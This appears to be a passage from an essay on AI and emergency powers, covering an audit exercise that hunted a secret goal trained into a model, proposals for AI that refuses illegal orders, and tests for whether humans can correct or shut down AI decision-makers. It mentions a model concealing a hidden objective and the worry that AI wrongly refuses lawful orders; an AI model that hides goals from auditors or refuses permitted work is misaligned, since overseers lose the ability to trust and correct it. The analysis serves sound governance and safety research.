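Checking for hidden loyalties can work if the auditors have enough access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which four teams looked for a secret goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to stop them.

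Refusal is more controversial. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must. Commanders worry, as the Pentagon did about Claude, that a system would wrongly refuse a lawful order in battle and get people killed. An enemy might also learn how to trigger refusals. Hegseth objected that if a company decides what its system will refuse, an unelected executive has power over the military.

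A legislature could answer that last objection by listing the forbidden orders itself, such as orders to use force against parliament or stop an election. Without such a law, the Washington ruling could discourage the safeguard. The judges accepted that the way a company trains its model could limit military operations and so create a supply chain risk, and a future defence secretary might say the same about a model trained to refuse to help with a coup.

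An AI system that obeys the law could still assist repression, because emergency powers can make repression legal. The Reichstag Fire Decree of 1933 suspended the right to personal liberty, so such a system might have helped with the arrests that followed. A safer system would refuse a short list of acts even if a decree authorised them, much as some treaties bar governments from suspending certain rights.

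### Letting AI make emergency decisions

A government might also hand decisions to AI because people are too slow. A cyberattack can spread to thousands of computers before a minister can respond, and defensive software already blocks many attacks without human approval.

Some emergency measures are already automatic. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, and the German curfews of 2021 took effect when local infections passed a fixed number. But legislators or regulators chose those rules in advance, and anyone could read them. An AI system with discretion would decide whether a danger was serious and how to respond.

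*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) offers tests for giving authority to AI, though its subject is government in general. It divides accountability into three parts: people can see how a decision was made, somebody has to justify it, and somebody suffers consequences if it was bad. An emergency declaration made by AI could fail all three. Canadian judges could examine the evidence that ministers had in 2022, but they would learn little from a minister who said she had trusted a system whose reasoning nobody could follow, and dismissing or fining the system would be meaningless.

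One answer is to hold the minister responsible for choosing to rely on the AI system. That is fair if she could have checked or cancelled its decision, but much less fair if the decision took effect in two seconds. Another is to judge the system by its record, as patients judge a surgeon whose methods they do not understand. Grave emergencies are too rare to provide much of a record, so the evidence would come mainly from simulations.

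Rost also requires that identifiable human institutions be able to correct or shut down the system using only the abilities they already have. He finds that an AI far more capable than people would fail four of his six tests. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, by limiting the AI's scope and by making the arrangement robust under stress. He thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and would have no real means of contesting its power. He warns that the checks would weaken together, since all of them rely on people being able to understand what the AI is doing.

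His standard is demanding because a proposal must pass all six tests, and he admits that existing institutions do not pass them all perfectly. An American president who has ten minutes to decide on nuclear retaliation is hardly accountable either. That may justify accepting AI for a few narrow tasks that people do badly. For example, a system could disconnect an infected hospital network for an hour, after which a named official would have to confirm or reverse the decision. If a system could declare the emergency, extend it or order soldiers into the streets, the official could undo little of what it had done.
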